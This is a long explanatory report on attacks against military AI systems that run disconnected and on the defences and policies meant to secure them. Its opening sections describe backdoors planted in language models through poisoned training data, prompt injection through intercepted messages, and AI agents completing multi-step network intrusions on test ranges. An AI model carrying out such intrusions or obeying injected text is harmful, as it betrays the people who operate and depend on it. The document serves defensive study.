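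The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

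The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to its job. During this training, the team planted a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. An army that adapts a commercial model to its own reports is fine-tuning it, and Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data.

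These were laboratory models, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a much larger commercial model leak secret data. Two later experiments show how much depends on the behaviour the attacker wants:

- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a trigger could make a model produce a planted response in a command-line task. In a model with 4 billion weights, the trigger worked in 1.1 per cent of attempts after the first round of training. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, it worked in 12.5 per cent, with results ranging from 1.9 to 22.4 per cent. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, about 600 times the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.
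- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted posts in public discussions to make models favour one answer over another. Much of this effect disappeared in later training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of it, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that later training includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but rarely includes the trigger, so nothing corrects the backdoor.

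Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor by chance. In the command-line experiment, models gave the planted response in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the trigger was absent. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. The National Academies conclude that testing against all possible triggers is infeasible.

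The risk is relevant to current military systems. At the American-led exercise African Lion in 2026, soldiers put questions to the targeting platform Maven in plain English. *AI warfare is here* (CBS News, 2026) reports, citing military and industry sources, that this interface relied on Anthropic's Claude. Nobody has shown that an enemy has poisoned any model in military use, but an army using a poisoned model would probably not know it.

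An enemy can poison the training data of image models more directly, by arranging what the cameras see. The National Academies warn that camouflage and deception can do this without a break-in to any system. A forward server that saves unusual frames for retraining would probably save images of an odd-looking decoy, and the next model could learn from them to misidentify objects. Labellers may notice the deception, but only if they know what the object really was.

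On a closed network, the developer may never see the strange outputs that would reveal a backdoor in the model. The crew can't remove the backdoor by reloading the supposedly known-good copy, because that copy contains it too.

### The update channel

An intruder who attacks through updates needs a signing key, control of the server that distributes the files, or access to the drive a courier carries. The intruder can then replace a model or its surrounding software on many devices at once, much as the Viasat attacker used management commands to hit many devices. Sen and Dasgupta also describe attacks on the bootloader, the small program that starts a device. Malicious code at that level can alter sensor data or redirect the model, and a crew cannot remove it by reloading only the model.

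A weak connection gives some protection against malicious updates, because a post that receives updates by courier once a month may learn of a malicious one before it arrives. But if the post has already installed it, the warning and the repair may take just as long to arrive. Until then, the soldiers have little reason to doubt the update because their screen showed "accepted".

In federated learning, any participant can alter the common model. The changes to one weight from the three posts with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples averaged +0.017. If an enemy captures the smallest post and sends a change of −0.5 instead of +0.02, the average becomes 0.1 × (−0.5) − 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.03 = −0.035, so a post with a tenth of the data reverses the direction of the change. A value this extreme would stand out, but an attacker could send smaller ones over many rounds. Sen and Dasgupta note that malicious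 changes are hard to distinguish from those that reflect unusual local conditions, because the central server has no access to the units' data.

### The network

The best public evidence on how well weapon systems withstand intruders comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed the results of the Pentagon's own security tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined, often with only simple tools. In one case, two testers gained initial access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On one system, only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment had been corrected.

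GAO did not name the weapons. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic, but GAO concluded that the tests had probably found only a fraction of the weaknesses, because they were short and limited in scope. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance, but that three of the five weapon contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. None of these reviews was about AI, but an AI model installed on such a system inherits its passwords, unpatched software and connections.

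An intruder on the network can disrupt an AI system without knowing any machine learning. He can shift the coordinates attached to a correct detection, delay the video by ten seconds or delete every tenth alarm. These attacks leave the model intact, so checking its weights would not reveal them. If the intruder interferes only with the live feed, the system may also process stored test images correctly, and the technician would then suspect the camera.

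Attacks can be hard for users to recognise. In one of GAO's cases, a test team repeatedly rebooted a system to imitate an attacker, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Machine-learning models make unexplained errors even when they work properly. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office based on five scenarios, warns that governments may be unable to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, or to work out who was responsible. A commander could retaliate for a software fault or overlook the start of an offensive. A cut-off unit can check only its own logs, which an intruder may also have altered.

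### Attackers who use AI themselves

Breaking into an unfamiliar network used to take a skilled team. The UK AI Security Institute measures how much of such an intrusion an AI model can carry out alone, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range imitates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the institute's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Ten times the computing budget improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no more skill from the person running the model.

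In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. More capable models have appeared since.

The companies that run the strongest models can refuse dangerous requests and suspend accounts, but they cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private hardware. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate is for general ability, so the lag in hacking skill may differ. If it is about right, a server that has gone a year without patches is exposed to freely available models as capable as the best closed models released after its last patch and at least four to eight months ago.

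The range results do not show that an AI model can break into a defended military network. The institute's range had no staff watching for intruders, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Its designers also made sure there was a complete route to full control, which a real network may not have. Many weapon systems use specialised equipment and radio protocols not found in offices. An attacker also has to get his tools inside an air-gapped network, where a model running in a distant data centre cannot send them commands.

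However, because the range has no defenders, it may resemble a forward post more than a well-run headquarters. Soldiers at a forward post use the server for other work, and probably nobody reads its security alerts at night. An attacker who got past the outer barrier might meet about as little opposition as the models did on the range.

### The sensors

An attacker can cause errors through an AI system's sensors without breaking into a computer. One way is to use an adversarial input, which is an object, image, signal or text made to cause a model to err. To design one for a camera, the attacker usually looks for a pattern that strongly lowers the model's score for the correct label, then prints or paints it. Having a copy of the model helps, but a pattern made for one model sometimes works on another.

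In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Song, Eykholt and colleagues designed patterns to make YOLOv2, a detector widely used at the time, miss a stop sign. They covered the sign with a printed poster, or put stickers on it, and filmed it with a moving camera. They also tested the poster on Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design.

| Detector and pattern | Video frames with the sign missed, indoors | Outdoors |
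|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, poster | Over 85% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv2, stickers | Over 85% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster made for YOLOv2 | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The outdoor tests were more realistic than the indoor laboratory tests because they had natural light and a real background, but the attackers chose the place and time, and nobody was trying to stop them. The attack worked less well outdoors, and much less well against the detector it was not designed for. A stop sign is also flat and always looks much the same, whereas a tank has to escape detection from many angles, at a distance and when muddy.

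A camera takes many frames, so a system can miss an object in some of them and still find it. The rule for combining frames can therefore matter as much as the detector. If the poster hides the sign in 72.5 per cent of frames and each frame is independent, a system that reports an object after one detection has a 0.725¹⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of missing the sign in ten consecutive frames. A system that waits for five consecutive detections, to avoid false alarms, has only a 0.275⁵, or 0.16 per cent, chance of finding it in any given five frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real failures come in runs and the true figures would differ.

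Adversarial inputs can also be text. A language model receives its instructions and the documents to be summarised as one stream of text, and can't always distinguish between them. An enemy who expects their messages to be intercepted and processed by a model can therefore attack it without access to the server. A message written to look like an instruction may cause the model to leave something out of its summary.

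Other attacks imitate or replay a sensor's signal. Sen and Dasgupta describe false data, copied messages and imitation signals that distort a model's answers without changing the model. For example, false satellite-navigation signals can give a drone the wrong position, so it may correctly identify a vehicle but report it in the wrong village.

Developers can retrain a model once they have examples of the pattern that fooled it. According to the National Academies, however, such defences do not work against new kinds of attack, so someone has to keep updating them. A device cut off from its developers does not receive these updates.

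### The captured device

An attacker who has a device in his own workshop has more time to examine it than he would on a live network. He may be able to copy the model's weights, read the list of objects it recognises and recover passwords or keys. The list alone could show him which of his vehicles the other side cannot yet identify.

Companies often fail to secure AI models on devices that strangers can hold, such as mobile phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. In 41 per cent of these, the models had no protection and anyone could copy them from the app's files. The researchers could also extract models from 66 per cent of the apps that did use protection or encryption, with fairly simple methods. Military equipment may be better protected, but a maker that adapts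 commercial software for a cheap drone may also adopt its weaknesses.

Even with stronger protection, a model can leak, because a processor gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with its calculations. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recorded these signals from Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running models on small devices. They recovered the settings that define a model's structure, such as the type and size of each layer, with 99.91 per cent accuracy. The attack took place in a laboratory and required specialised equipment and direct access to the chip. It did not recover the weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy. A state with an electronics laboratory and several captured drones could plausibly carry out both the attack and the training.

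An attacker may be able to copy the model without opening the device. He can show pictures to the camera, record the labels and train his own model to produce the same ones. A detector that processes 30 images per second can label almost 2.6 million pictures in a day. A cloud provider could notice that one customer was sending millions of strange pictures and block the account, but the maker of a captured drone has no way of knowing that someone is querying it.

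The National Academies found in 2023 that much of the research on attacking AI requires unimpeded access to the model, which they considered unlikely for Air Force systems with ordinary protections. That judgment is reasonable for a computer on an air base, but much less so for an armed drone, which may land behind enemy lines without exploding and give the enemy that access when captured.

### DARPA's SABER programme

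In 2025 DARPA began recruiting for SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to test such attacks outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most earlier demonstrations, researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, so their findings may not hold in a real operation. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-controlled vehicles and drones in realistic exercises.

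*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight places where the red team could interfere. They range from the surroundings that supply training images, through sensors, databases and the model itself, to the scene in view during a mission, where the team could place a trigger or pattern. The team may combine painted objects, hacking and electronic warfare, but the resulting damage must affect the AI, so jamming a radio link is not enough on its own.

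The first exercise uses a self-driving ground vehicle, which the red team tries to slow down by interfering with its perception. The second uses a drone with rotors on a reconnaissance or strike mission, and the team tries to make the mission fail. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment takes at least a week, and the red team receives different amounts of information about its target. This should show how much an attack depends on knowing the model.

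DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 8 metres per second normally and 4 under attack, so P is 0.5. If T and C are both 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.22. By the third experiment, the score has to be 20 per cent higher than in the first, or 2.67 here. The team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to 2.8 metres per second with T and C unchanged, or by finding a quicker or cheaper way to cause the original slowdown.

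SABER covers recognition and control models but not language models. DARPA states that it is not interested in developing defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks. The plan assumes that the vehicles operate independently, so it may not show how one deception affects a swarm.

No results appear to be public as of December 2026. The contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The programme is classified at the secret level, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may never see the detailed findings, and the lack of public results doesn't show whether the attacks work.

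The vehicles may reach soldiers before any results do. A question in DARPA's FAQ refers to the ground vehicles as those of RACER, the agency's programme for driverless off-road vehicles, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. In mid-October four RACER vehicles searched a range in Kentucky for simulated enemies, navigating and detecting targets by themselves, but a human had to approve every shot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the testers consider the vehicles ready for use and that further tests with serving soldiers were due in December.

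## Security measures for cut-off systems and the rules that require them

A drone that lands behind enemy lines has no guard and no connection to a server, so its defences have to work on board from startup. Most of these defences use two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature shows who approved that fingerprint. The issuing office signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The public key doesn't have to be secret, so a drone can carry it and check signatures without a connection.

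### From power-on to a running model

Secure boot prevents a device from starting software that the right office has not signed:

1. The processor first runs a small program stored permanently in the chip, next to the fingerprint of the maker's public key.
2. This program checks the signature on the bootloader and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the AI software and the weights.

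If a check fails, the device either halts or boots a spare copy, so it will not run a malicious bootloader or a model whose weights an attacker has altered on the disk. Secure boot works just as well offline, but it depends on the signing key still being secret and the permanent program having no flaw. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could not repair it with an update, and anyone holding one of those phones could exploit it. A similar flaw in a drone's processor would remain for the life of the drone.

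The device also needs a counter that only goes up, so that nobody can load an old version with a valid signature and a known weakness. Even then, secure boot does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the office signed it, or against an intruder who breaks in after start-up. Sen and Dasgupta add that installing the right keys across a large, mixed fleet is hard.

**Attestation.** A device can also prove to others what it has started. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds one running value. Before each program starts, the chip updates that value:

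new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

An altered program changes the running value, and an attacker cannot set it back to the correct one because the chip only accepts additions. To check a drone, another computer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number and the running value with a key that never leaves the chip, and the other computer compares the value with a list of approved ones. The random number prevents a compromised drone from replaying an old answer.

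The crew's tablet or another drone can do the checking if it has an up-to-date list. A device with no one nearby can use sealing. When engineers install the model, they set the TPM to release the key to the weights only if the running value is correct. A device with altered software then cannot unlock the model. Both methods show only which programs the device started, so the value stays the same if an intruder later takes over an approved program.

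Encrypting a model's weights makes them useless to someone who removes the storage chip and copies it. This adds little delay, since a processor that decrypts one gigabyte per second can decrypt a 3.5-gigabyte language model in 3.5 seconds. Where the key is kept matters more than the cipher, and encryption gives hardly any protection if the key is stored on the same disk as the weights.

To run the model, the device has to decrypt the weights into its working memory, where a captor with the right equipment may be able to read them. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a closed-off area that other software on the device cannot read. Sen and Dasgupta note that these environments slow computation, remain vulnerable to some side-channel attacks, and are missing from many of the smallest processors. They may also leave the weights exposed if the weights have to move to a separate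 graphics chip.

Makers can give every drone its own key, so that a key stolen from one does not open the files of another. This gives the fleet only limited protection, because all the drones carry the same model, and a captor who extracts the weights from one has the model used by all of them.

Keeping the key off a strike drone until launch is safer. The crew then loads it into memory that loses its contents when the power fails, so a crash that breaks the battery connection also erases the key. However, if the computer restarts in flight, the drone loses access to its model.

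### Separating the model from the controls

A vision model depends on a large amount of software, much of it open-source code written outside the weapon's team. Engineers should assume that an intruder will eventually get into it. Isolation limits what an intruder can do next. The vision software runs in its own compartment and can send the flight controller only one kind of message, such as the position of a box in the image with a label and a confidence figure. The flight controller rejects any other message and any turn or dive outside its limits.

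*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a concept paper on security for disconnected sensors and drones, proposes a separate component, which the AI cannot bypass, to check every action against limits set before the mission. Designers can put this component on its own small processor, in a protected area of the main one, or behind a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones. A separate processor adds weight and expense but shares the least with the AI. The other two options are cheaper but only as secure as the software that isolates the component from the AI.

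That software is usually the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. A single mistake in the kernel can open every compartment. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) presents a kernel with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code does what its specification describes for every possible input. The proof rules out classes of error that intruders commonly exploit, such as writing data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Proving the kernel's code, about 8,700 lines, took roughly 20 person-years, which is why nobody has proved a complete weapon system in this way.

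### The HACMS tests

DARPA tested the idea on vehicles between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Teams rebuilt the software of a small commercial quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team then attacked both aircraft.

*The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed HACMS at different times, describes the programme. At the start, the red team could take over the quadcopter with little difficulty. The developers then rewrote its flight software in a programming language that excludes common memory errors. Given six weeks and the complete source code, the red team found no way into the rebuilt system. The developers later added a second onboard computer running seL4.

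On Little Bird, engineers moved the mission computer to seL4 and put the camera software in its own virtual machine. They put much of the old code into compartments rather than rewriting it all. Klein and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the testers received full control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken in. They could crash the camera software, but they could not get out of the compartment or interfere with the flight.

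The Little Bird test is more useful for military AI, because an army can often put a vision system in a compartment but can seldom rewrite one from scratch. However, the failed attack shows only that one team did not succeed in a few weeks. The proof of seL4 also assumes that the processor works as documented, and it does not cover jamming, false satellite signals or the faint electromagnetic emissions that can reveal a model's structure.

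The proof does not cover a neural network's judgement either, because a proof needs an exact specification. A rule such as "this program may not write to that memory" is exact, but nobody can define a picture of a tank in terms of pixels, which is why the army needs a trained model. Researchers can prove narrower statements about a network, for example that its label for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Sen and Dasgupta list such certified methods among the defences against adversarial inputs, but warn that they often make training more complex or the model slower. The methods also cover only small changes to known images. On a drone rebuilt like Little Bird, a painted pattern could still make the model label a tractor as a tank, and the proven kernel would pass that label to the flight controller unchanged.

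### Proving identity without a server

Zero trust, the approach that now dominates American policy, requires a fresh check of who is asking, from which device, and with what permission for each request to open a file or run a program. Older networks checked users when they connected and largely trusted them afterward. The National Academies recommend zero trust for the Air Force's AI because testers cannot try every possible intrusion in advance. The Pentagon's strategy sets fiscal 2027 as the target date for adopting it across all its information systems. But a central service normally does the checking, and a forward server without a connection cannot reach it. According to *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, no existing framework explains how continuous verification should work in that case.

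A cut-off unit has to bring the answers along. Before the mission, the central office gives each soldier a credential, a small signed file on a card that contains a name, a public key, a list of permissions and an expiry date. The forward server holds the office's public key. When a soldier logs in, this happens:

1. The server checks the office's signature on the credential, its expiry date and the permissions.
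2. It sends the card a random number.
3. The card signs the number with a private key that never leaves it, after the soldier has typed a PIN.
4. The server checks this signature with the public key in the credential and grants the listed permissions.

If the enemy captures a card and learns the PIN, the central office can cancel the credential, but the cut-off server does not receive the cancellation and will accept the card until it expires. A 30-day credential stolen at a random moment works for another 15 days on average. A 72-hour credential reduces that average to 36 hours, but a post that a courier reaches once a week would then be locked out for four days in every seven.

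A list of cancelled credentials helps even when the link is weak. One with 1,000 eight-byte serial numbers and a modern signature is about 11 kilobytes and takes about a third of a second to send at 256 kilobits per second. An enemy can block the list by jamming the link, so the server still needs expiry dates as a fallback.

**Authority that shrinks with time.** *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* proposes a compromise between full access and none. The longer a device goes without contact, the less it allows. With t as the time since the last successful check, the default schedule has four levels, and commanders can change the thresholds for each mission. The paper applies the idea to autonomous sensors and drones. On a decision-support server, the levels might work like this:

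| Time since last check (t) | Level | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Full | Everything, including adding users and exporting files |
| 24 to 48 hours | Reduced | Normal work, but no new users and no bulk exports |
| 48 to 72 hours | Minimal | View feeds and labels |
| 72 hours or more | Essential | View raw feeds and send reports |

A thief with a stolen card then has less to steal each day, while the crew can still make some use of the server. The permissions come from a package that commanders, lawyers and safety officers sign before the mission. The paper acknowledges that such a package cannot capture everything a commander intends, and that a cautious default applies in situations it doesn't cover.

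All of this depends on the clock. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by less than two seconds a day, or 52 seconds a month, which hardly matters. But a captor who sets the clock back by three days restores the device's full authority. Satellite time does not solve this, because the enemy can imitate the signals. The paper therefore requires a security chip with a counter that nobody can turn back and a clock that detects interference. A device without such hardware should start with the lowest level of authority and need a person's approval for anything consequential.

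The clock can also fail by accident. If its battery dies, the clock may reset to 1 January 1970. The device should detect that this date is before the mission began, treat it as a sign of tampering and stop all autonomous operation.

Proving a sender's identity also takes up radio time. A powerful quantum computer, if somebody builds one, could forge the signatures in common use today, and the replacements are much longer. A traditional signature is 64 bytes and takes a twentieth of a second to send over a radio link of 9.6 kilobits per second. One of the new standard types is 3,309 bytes and takes 2.8 seconds. The paper suggests that ground sensors use a 32-byte tag, calculated with a secret key they share with the receiver, for routine reports and keep full signatures for the two to four important detections they make on a typical day. A receiver can trust the tag but cannot prove to a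 third party who made it, because both sides hold the same key.

The architecture is plausible, but it has not been built or tested. It comes from a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The estimate that its checks would add about 15 milliseconds on a small processor is based on published benchmarks and the author's own projections.

### Updates that survive a stolen key

If a maker signs all its updates with one key, a thief with that key can install anything on every device in the fleet. Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine addressed this in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), which became the basis of The Update Framework (TUF). TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

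| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all roles | Replace the other keys and take over the system |
| Targets | Fingerprints of the approved files | Approve a malicious file, but not make devices accept it |
| Snapshot | The list of file versions that belong together | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | Hold devices on an old version |

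The timestamp key has to sign something new every day or so, so it is kept on a connected server, which makes it the easiest key to steal, though it is also the least useful to a thief. A thief could do the most damage with root keys, so TUF lets an organisation give them to several people and require a minimum number of signatures. Suppose three officers each hold a root key, any two of them must sign, and each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys in a year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. The thefts would not be independent if all three officers kept their keys in the same safe.

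Uptane adapts TUF for cars. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute presented it in 2016, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. A car contains dozens of computers from different suppliers, and software that is correct for one model may be wrong for another. Uptane therefore uses an image repository, which lists all genuine software and whose keys stay offline, and a director, a connected server that selects the software for each car. The car's main computer accepts a file only if the two sources' records of it match.

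An attacker who takes over the director can order a car to install a bad combination of genuine software, which may itself be dangerous, but he needs both sets of keys to introduce software of his own. An army could divide authority the same way, with a testing office far from the front signing approved models and each maintenance base acting as director for its own drones. An enemy who overran a base could use the captured keys to choose among tested models, but not to sign a poisoned one.

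Neither scheme needs a live connection, because a courier's drive can carry the signed lists along with the files. The difficulty is with expiry dates. If the timestamp is valid for one day and the courier needs three, it will have expired when the drive arrives, and the server should reject it. The army can allow two weeks instead, but if an enemy then stops the couriers or steals the timestamp key, the post could go up to two weeks without any sign that it is missing an update. Uptane's director also needs a record of what each vehicle already runs, which the courier has to carry back to base.

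### Logs, tamper sensors and erasure

A hash chain shows whether an intruder has edited a cut-off system's log. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, so changing Tuesday's entry breaks the link to every later one. An intruder with full control of the server can still calculate a new chain from Tuesday onwards, or delete the latest entries. To guard against this, the server can send the latest fingerprint to headquarters once a day. The fingerprint is 32 bytes long and takes a thousandth of a second to send at 256 kilobits per second. If the unit has no link, the security chip can store the fingerprint with a counter, or the duty officer can copy its first few characters into a notebook.

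Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping a complete log. Ten detections a second at 200 bytes each come to 173 megabytes a day, or about five gigabytes a month. But a complete log would be very useful to a captor, since it shows what the system detected and missed. The server can encrypt each entry with a public key, while only headquarters holds the private key needed to read it. The server then cannot decrypt its own log, so the crew cannot use those entries to find a fault.

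The last protections work after a system is captured. Tamper sensors detect when someone opens the case. They may be a switch, a light sensor, or a mesh of fine wires that breaks when drilled, and a small separate battery keeps them running when the main power is off. They can trigger zeroization, the deliberate erasure of keys, weights or data. The ground sensors in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* would erase their secrets this way and would also shut themselves down at the end of a 30-day mission.

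Encryption makes erasure fast. Overwriting a language model's weights can take half a minute or more, and flash storage may still keep stray copies of old data afterward. If the weights are encrypted, the device only has to destroy the 32-byte key, which takes well under a millisecond. This works if there is no other copy of the key, the battery still has power, and the captor has not found a way past the tamper sensors. A state laboratory with several captured drones can sacrifice a few to learn where the sensors are.

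People are a poor substitute for a system that destroys classified material automatically. In April 2001 an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy equipment by hitting it with an axe and pouring hot coffee over it. A review by the US Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) found that the crew had hardly trained for this, and that China had very probably obtained classified material the crew had failed to destroy.

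A captor can get around zeroization by leaving the case shut and querying the model through the camera to copy it. A time limit, or a requirement that the crew's controller unlock the model again after each flight, can stop this, but either can also lock out the crew.

### American law for fiscal 2026 and its successor

All these measures have been on sale in some form for years, and whether a military AI system has them depends largely on what its buyer requires. In the United States, Congress sets many of those requirements in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections deal directly with the security of the Pentagon's AI.

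U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide policy for AI cybersecurity into effect. The policy must cover specific threats, including tampering with models, copying them by querying them, hostile instructions hidden in text, attacks through suppliers, and "model serialization attacks", in which a model file runs hidden code when loaded. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and requirements for training staff. The section requires a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on current practice, its gaps, and unauthorised AI software, including models from "foreign countries of concern".

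U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) addresses contractors by ordering a framework of cybersecurity and physical security for AI systems the Pentagon acquires. The section defines these systems to include weights, source code, training data and the software for testing a model's trustworthiness. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and the strictest tier must give the most capable systems protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which include the government's classified networks. The Pentagon must amend its procurement rules or take similar action to make the framework binding. In *CMMC for AI*, Matthew Ferraro of the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the section "an important first".

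The duties are weaker than they look. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress report to Congress, again 16 June 2026, but none for finishing the framework. It places no new obligations on contractors until the procurement rules change. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish what it produces, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it met the deadlines. Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favour speed, given its January 2026 AI strategy, and argue that Congress may have to press for a rigorous analysis.

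The larger problem for cut-off systems is that neither section mentions disconnected operation, capture or erasure. The two sections call for continuous monitoring and incident reports, which depend on a connection. Section 1513 is supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information on their own networks. An extension of that scheme would tend to protect model weights in a vendor's office better than weights on a crashed drone. If the department downloads a free model, there may be no contractor to bind, though the policy under section 1512 would still apply to the model's use.

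The Pentagon's Directive 5200.47E (2015) on anti-tamper covers capture more directly. It requires weapon programmes to protect their designated critical technology against an enemy who obtains the equipment. The directive predates the current use of AI, and it would protect a model's weights only if the programme designated them as critical.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) orders the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Companies don't have to follow the guidance unless a contract requires it.

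The successor act, for fiscal 2027, was not yet law in late November 2026. The House had passed its version. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June, but a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators were still working on a compromise when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon in the two chambers' drafts. A House Armed Services subcommittee text would expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring, under the heading of hardening weapon systems against cyberattack. Any of these provisions may change or be dropped before the final vote.

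### Policies, guides and civilian law

The Pentagon's most detailed advice for engineers is its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The guide explains how to adapt the Risk Management Framework to AI, from the training data to the retirement of a model, and adds no duties of its own. The framework is the compulsory process through which American military systems get an official's permission to operate. Staff choose security controls from a long government catalogue, show that they work, and keep checking them. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a faster successor to the framework, so the guide may need revision before many projects have used it.

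Britain's requirements are in an internal policy, *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. It requires named senior officers to answer for the use of AI, and it asks teams to assess risks and collect evidence of dependability throughout a system's life. Dependability here covers ethics, law, safety and security. The directive leaves the choice of specific measures, such as secure boot, to other policies and the project team. Suppliers have to comply only as far as their contracts require.

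NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under "reliability", they promise to test the safety, security and robustness of AI within defined uses and throughout its life cycle. Under "governability", they promise to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is hard to do with a drone that has lost its link. NATO cannot punish a member that fails to do so.

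| Text | Force | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA 2026, section 1512 | Law | The Pentagon |
| NDAA 2026, section 1513 | Law | The Pentagon now; contractors after a change in procurement rules |
| Directive 5200.47E on anti-tamper | Binding department policy | Weapon programmes with designated critical technology |
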